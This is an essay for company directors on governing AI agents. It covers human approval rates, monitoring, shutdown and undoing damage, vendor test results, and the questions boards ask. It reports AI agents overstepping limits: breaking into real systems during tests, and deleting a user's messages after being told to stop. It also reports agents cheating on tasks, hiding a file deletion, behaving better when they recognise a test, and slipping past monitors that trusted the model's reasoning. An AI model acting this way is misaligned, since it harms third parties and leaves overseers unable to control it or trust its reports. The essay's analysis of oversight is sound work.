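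Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. When the researchers used a simpler question, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three of them. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, though the researchers suspected this was partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Asking the manufacturer's agent whether it would ever pay an unapproved supplier is therefore a poor way to find out.

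These were hacking exercises, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Even in the exercises, the explicit order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. So the manufacturer should write clear instructions, and can expect its agent to follow them nearly always. But it handles about 24,000 invoices a year, and an instruction that works 99.9% of the time would fail on about 24 of them.

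### "A person approves anything important"

If the bank requires a second person's approval, the company can be sure that somebody presses a button before any payment leaves, but not that they read the invoice first.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but the website Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's comparison, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Anthropic published its data to justify replacing human approval with the classifier, so the findings need confirmation from other evidence.

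Other studies find that people do better than this, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

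Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and blocked even less, mainly because they usually chose the rule "ask me" and then said yes. Participants felt in control under every arrangement, so a manager's report of feeling in control of an agent gives the board little evidence that the manager is in control.

Experts overlook errors too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the basic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

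A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an approver who sees a bad invoice once a month will have stopped looking for one by the time the next arrives.

Commercial pressure reduces review further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output. The share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers hadn't become any faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from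 224 organisations and also found that human review tended to fall as signs of automation rose.

Better software may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 report on three user studies, found that a redesigned screen helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that all this evidence is limited because most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. A clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years might spot a forgery that a volunteer would miss, but might also be more bored and so check less carefully.

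Approval works best when it is rare and the approver has time. Hyrax reports that the users who approve 97% of individual requests reject 39% of the agent's plans, which come up less often and contain more to read. The manufacturer's main agent pays about 95 invoices each working day, and a clerk would need nearly eight hours to spend five minutes on each. New suppliers and changed bank details might come up only a few times a week, so a clerk could spend 20 minutes on each and telephone the supplier on a number from an old contract.

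### "Monitoring will catch it in time"

A monitor that must approve each action beforehand can prevent the failures it detects, while one that checks the records afterwards can only limit how long a failure lasts. Neither is guaranteed to catch every failure, so the company has to measure what share its monitor detects.

Detecting an AI incident can take months. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the models were online. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a set of records, and in August the company found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched 481 million records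 and found nothing else as serious.

The company also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifiers that protect users of its programming agent would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because they treated the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated as true.

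UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI's own security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Executives should instead ask for the time from the first bad action to its discovery, because most of the damage happens during that period.

The acceptable delay depends on the loss. The spare-parts agent can lose $100,000 a day, so a two-day delay is tolerable. But if it emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger, an alert even one second later is too late to prevent the disclosure.

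Catching one agent cheating may not stop others from doing so, either. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 34% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that finds one agent misbehaving should check every agent that could read that agent's work.

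The case for monitoring is still good. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases of overreach and deception by agents, but no agent in them effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all such cases if companies used it. The list predates the July disclosures, and Anthropic's tests have since shown that a monitor can read the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. The manufacturer can avoid that weakness by checking results instead of the model's reasoning, for example by using bank statements to see where the money went.

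### "We can switch it off and undo the damage"

Switching an agent off is much easier than undoing what it did. If the security chief cancels the agent's login and the bank freezes its account, the agent can't pay anyone, whatever the model does next. METR judges that agents are far from able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

An agent can ignore a command to stop, just as it can ignore any other instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An agent also needs a way to stop itself. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, the model was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems.

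Whether the company can undo an action depends on the action:

- **Payments.** A bank can sometimes recall a payment within hours. After that the company depends on whoever received it.
- **Deleted records.** The company can restore a backup, but loses whatever changed since the last copy. In one of Anthropic's incidents a model deleted a real company's records, and that company had not chosen to run the test.
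- **Leaked data.** Nobody can recall it.
- **Promises.** The company may have to keep them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of the refund rules.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because some errors are costly or irreversible and neither tests before release nor reviews of the output catch them all. The studies of human approval suggest that such supervision will often fail.

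A cheaper option is to make more actions reversible by delaying them. The bank could hold every first payment to a new account for 24 hours. Deleted files could stay for 30 days in a folder that the agent can't empty. The agent could draft emails to suppliers for a person to send the next morning. Delays like these would make "we can undo it" true for much of what an office agent does.

A company can also lose the practical ability to switch an agent off by coming to depend on it. If the manufacturer has dismissed its payment clerks, stopping the agent means not paying suppliers, so managers may wait until they are certain it's necessary.

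### "The vendor has already made it safe"

A vendor's tests are evidence about the model it tested in the setting it used, but they don't guarantee the same results for another model, another setting or the next version.

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks. In December the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own test results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

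Knowing who developed a model doesn't help much in predicting how often it will cheat. Of two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A software vendor that switches to a cheaper model from the same developer could make its product behave very differently.

A newer model isn't always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, with the developer's cybersecurity safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

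Test results may also make a model look better behaved than it is if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

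Vendors mostly test one agent at a time, but some customers run teams of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. The agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, but their cost goal made this impossible, so they had to choose between the two.

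Teams of AI agents usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With an older model, Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and often ignored or explained away dangers outside it. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a company can't use tests of a single agent to forecast how a team will behave.

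Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best approach was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements. Naming a safety lead without writing down the requirements worked with three of the five models but gave uneven results with the other two. Human organisations have the same problem and can address it similarly, by giving each decision one owner.

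Some safeguards are on by default only in certain editions of a product. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's automatic blocking of dangerous actions is now the default for individuals and small teams but remains optional for enterprise customers and those who build their own products on the model. The manufacturer's payment vendor may therefore never have turned on a safeguard that the developer advertises.

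A vendor's work still has value. A company choosing between a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and one that cheats in 62.8% should take the first, other things being equal. Models have also improved. When Anthropic recreated its most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release checks, because it had never tested that combination of circumstances. A customer's circumstances are likely to be at least as unfamiliar to the developer.

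### Why the expectations survive

In Deloitte's survey, 43% of chief financial officers were confident in their company's AI governance. Some surely have good reason to be, but a company can easily reassure its executives without making its use of AI much safer.

Reports to boards often reduce a risk to a colour. Green might mean that the agent makes few errors, that somebody has finished a checklist, or that nobody has assessed the risk. Anthropic's September assessment includes a table that rates three models from red to green on several behaviours. Claude Opus 4.7 gets a green for accepting that its environment was real, although it went on to attack a company it had correctly identified as real. The table gives the reason next to each colour, and Anthropic calls the ratings subjective. If a board paper copied only the colours, directors would see one green and two yellows for a serious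 incident.

Vendors have a commercial reason to sound certain, because a salesperson who promises that an AI agent stops fraud will probably sell more than one who quotes a detection rate with a margin of error. A director can compare the sales presentation with the contract, where the vendor may limit its liability to a year's fees.

Confident explanations of AI incidents can be premature even when they aren't part of a sales pitch. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said. Directors should expect the first account of any AI incident to change.

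Engineers tend to answer the part of a question that they can test. If a director asks whether the payment agent could ruin the company, the engineer may reply that it passed all 2,100 test invoices. That is true, but by the rule of three, the result is compatible with about 34 wrong payments a year. The CFO then tells the board that testing found no problems. Everyone has been honest, but the director now believes that the company has ruled out a disaster, when no one has examined that risk.

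### When ordinary precautions are enough

Many executives would say that this is too elaborate. For decades, companies have worked with careless employees and faulty software by setting spending limits, keeping backups, buying insurance and planning for disruptions, without ever needing a theory of why people make mistakes.

The 2026 incidents partly support them. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) draws a similar lesson. It applies the ordinary view to some of the most capable models in the world, arguing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

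The ordinary view is right for most companies and most agents. It holds if the agent can spend only what the company can afford to lose, the company can restore what the agent deletes, people could do the agent's work by hand for a few weeks, and any harm would fall mainly on the company itself. The spare-parts agent nearly meets these conditions. Its payments could cost the manufacturer $200,000 of the $40 million it has in the bank. The directors can leave that agent to managers and don't need an opinion about how its model reasons.

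But an ordinary limit works only if it is actually in place. Anthropic's incidents happened because the models had internet access when the people who ran the tests thought they didn't. A company can also be wrong about its payment cap, or about backups that nobody has tried to restore. Testing a limit usually takes minutes.

Ordinary precautions are also not enough when no limit can keep the loss tolerable. An agent that inspects brakes or advises on drug doses can injure people however low its spending cap. A company that holds millions of customers' medical records can't restore their privacy from a backup. A fallback doesn't help if it runs on the same model as the agent it replaces. And a developer of frontier models can't cap the harm a customer does with its product the way a bank caps a payment. In such cases the board has to rely partly on controls that only make a loss less likely,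 so it needs good measurements of how well they work and should be more willing to decide against using the agent at all.

### Three board questions, rewritten

**"Is our AI agent safe?"** Nobody can answer this question because it doesn't specify a loss or a limit. The board could instead ask, "What is the most this agent could cost us before somebody stopped it, which limits outside the model determine that figure, and when did we last test them?" For the spare-parts agent, the CFO could reply that the most it could cost the company through payments is $200,000, and that the bank rejected a test payment of $101,000 last month. The CFO might have to add that the company doesn't yet have a figure for leaked data.

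**"Do we have a human in the loop?"** The answer is nearly always yes, and directors nearly always learn nothing from it. They should instead ask which actions need a person's approval, how long people spend on each, and how many planted errors they caught last quarter. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each new supplier and caught 28 of 30 planted errors, directors can tell that the approval is real. A company whose reviewers approve every action in eight seconds, and have never been tested, should require approval for fewer actions and review each one more carefully.

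**"Can we trust the vendor?"** This question asks for an opinion of the vendor's character, but the board needs to know about the product. It can ask, "Which model is our agent running on today, what has changed since we last tested it in our own setup, and what did that test find?" The manufacturer's staff may find they can't answer the first part because the vendor won't tell them. The audit committee can then keep the agent's cap where it is until the vendor discloses the model.
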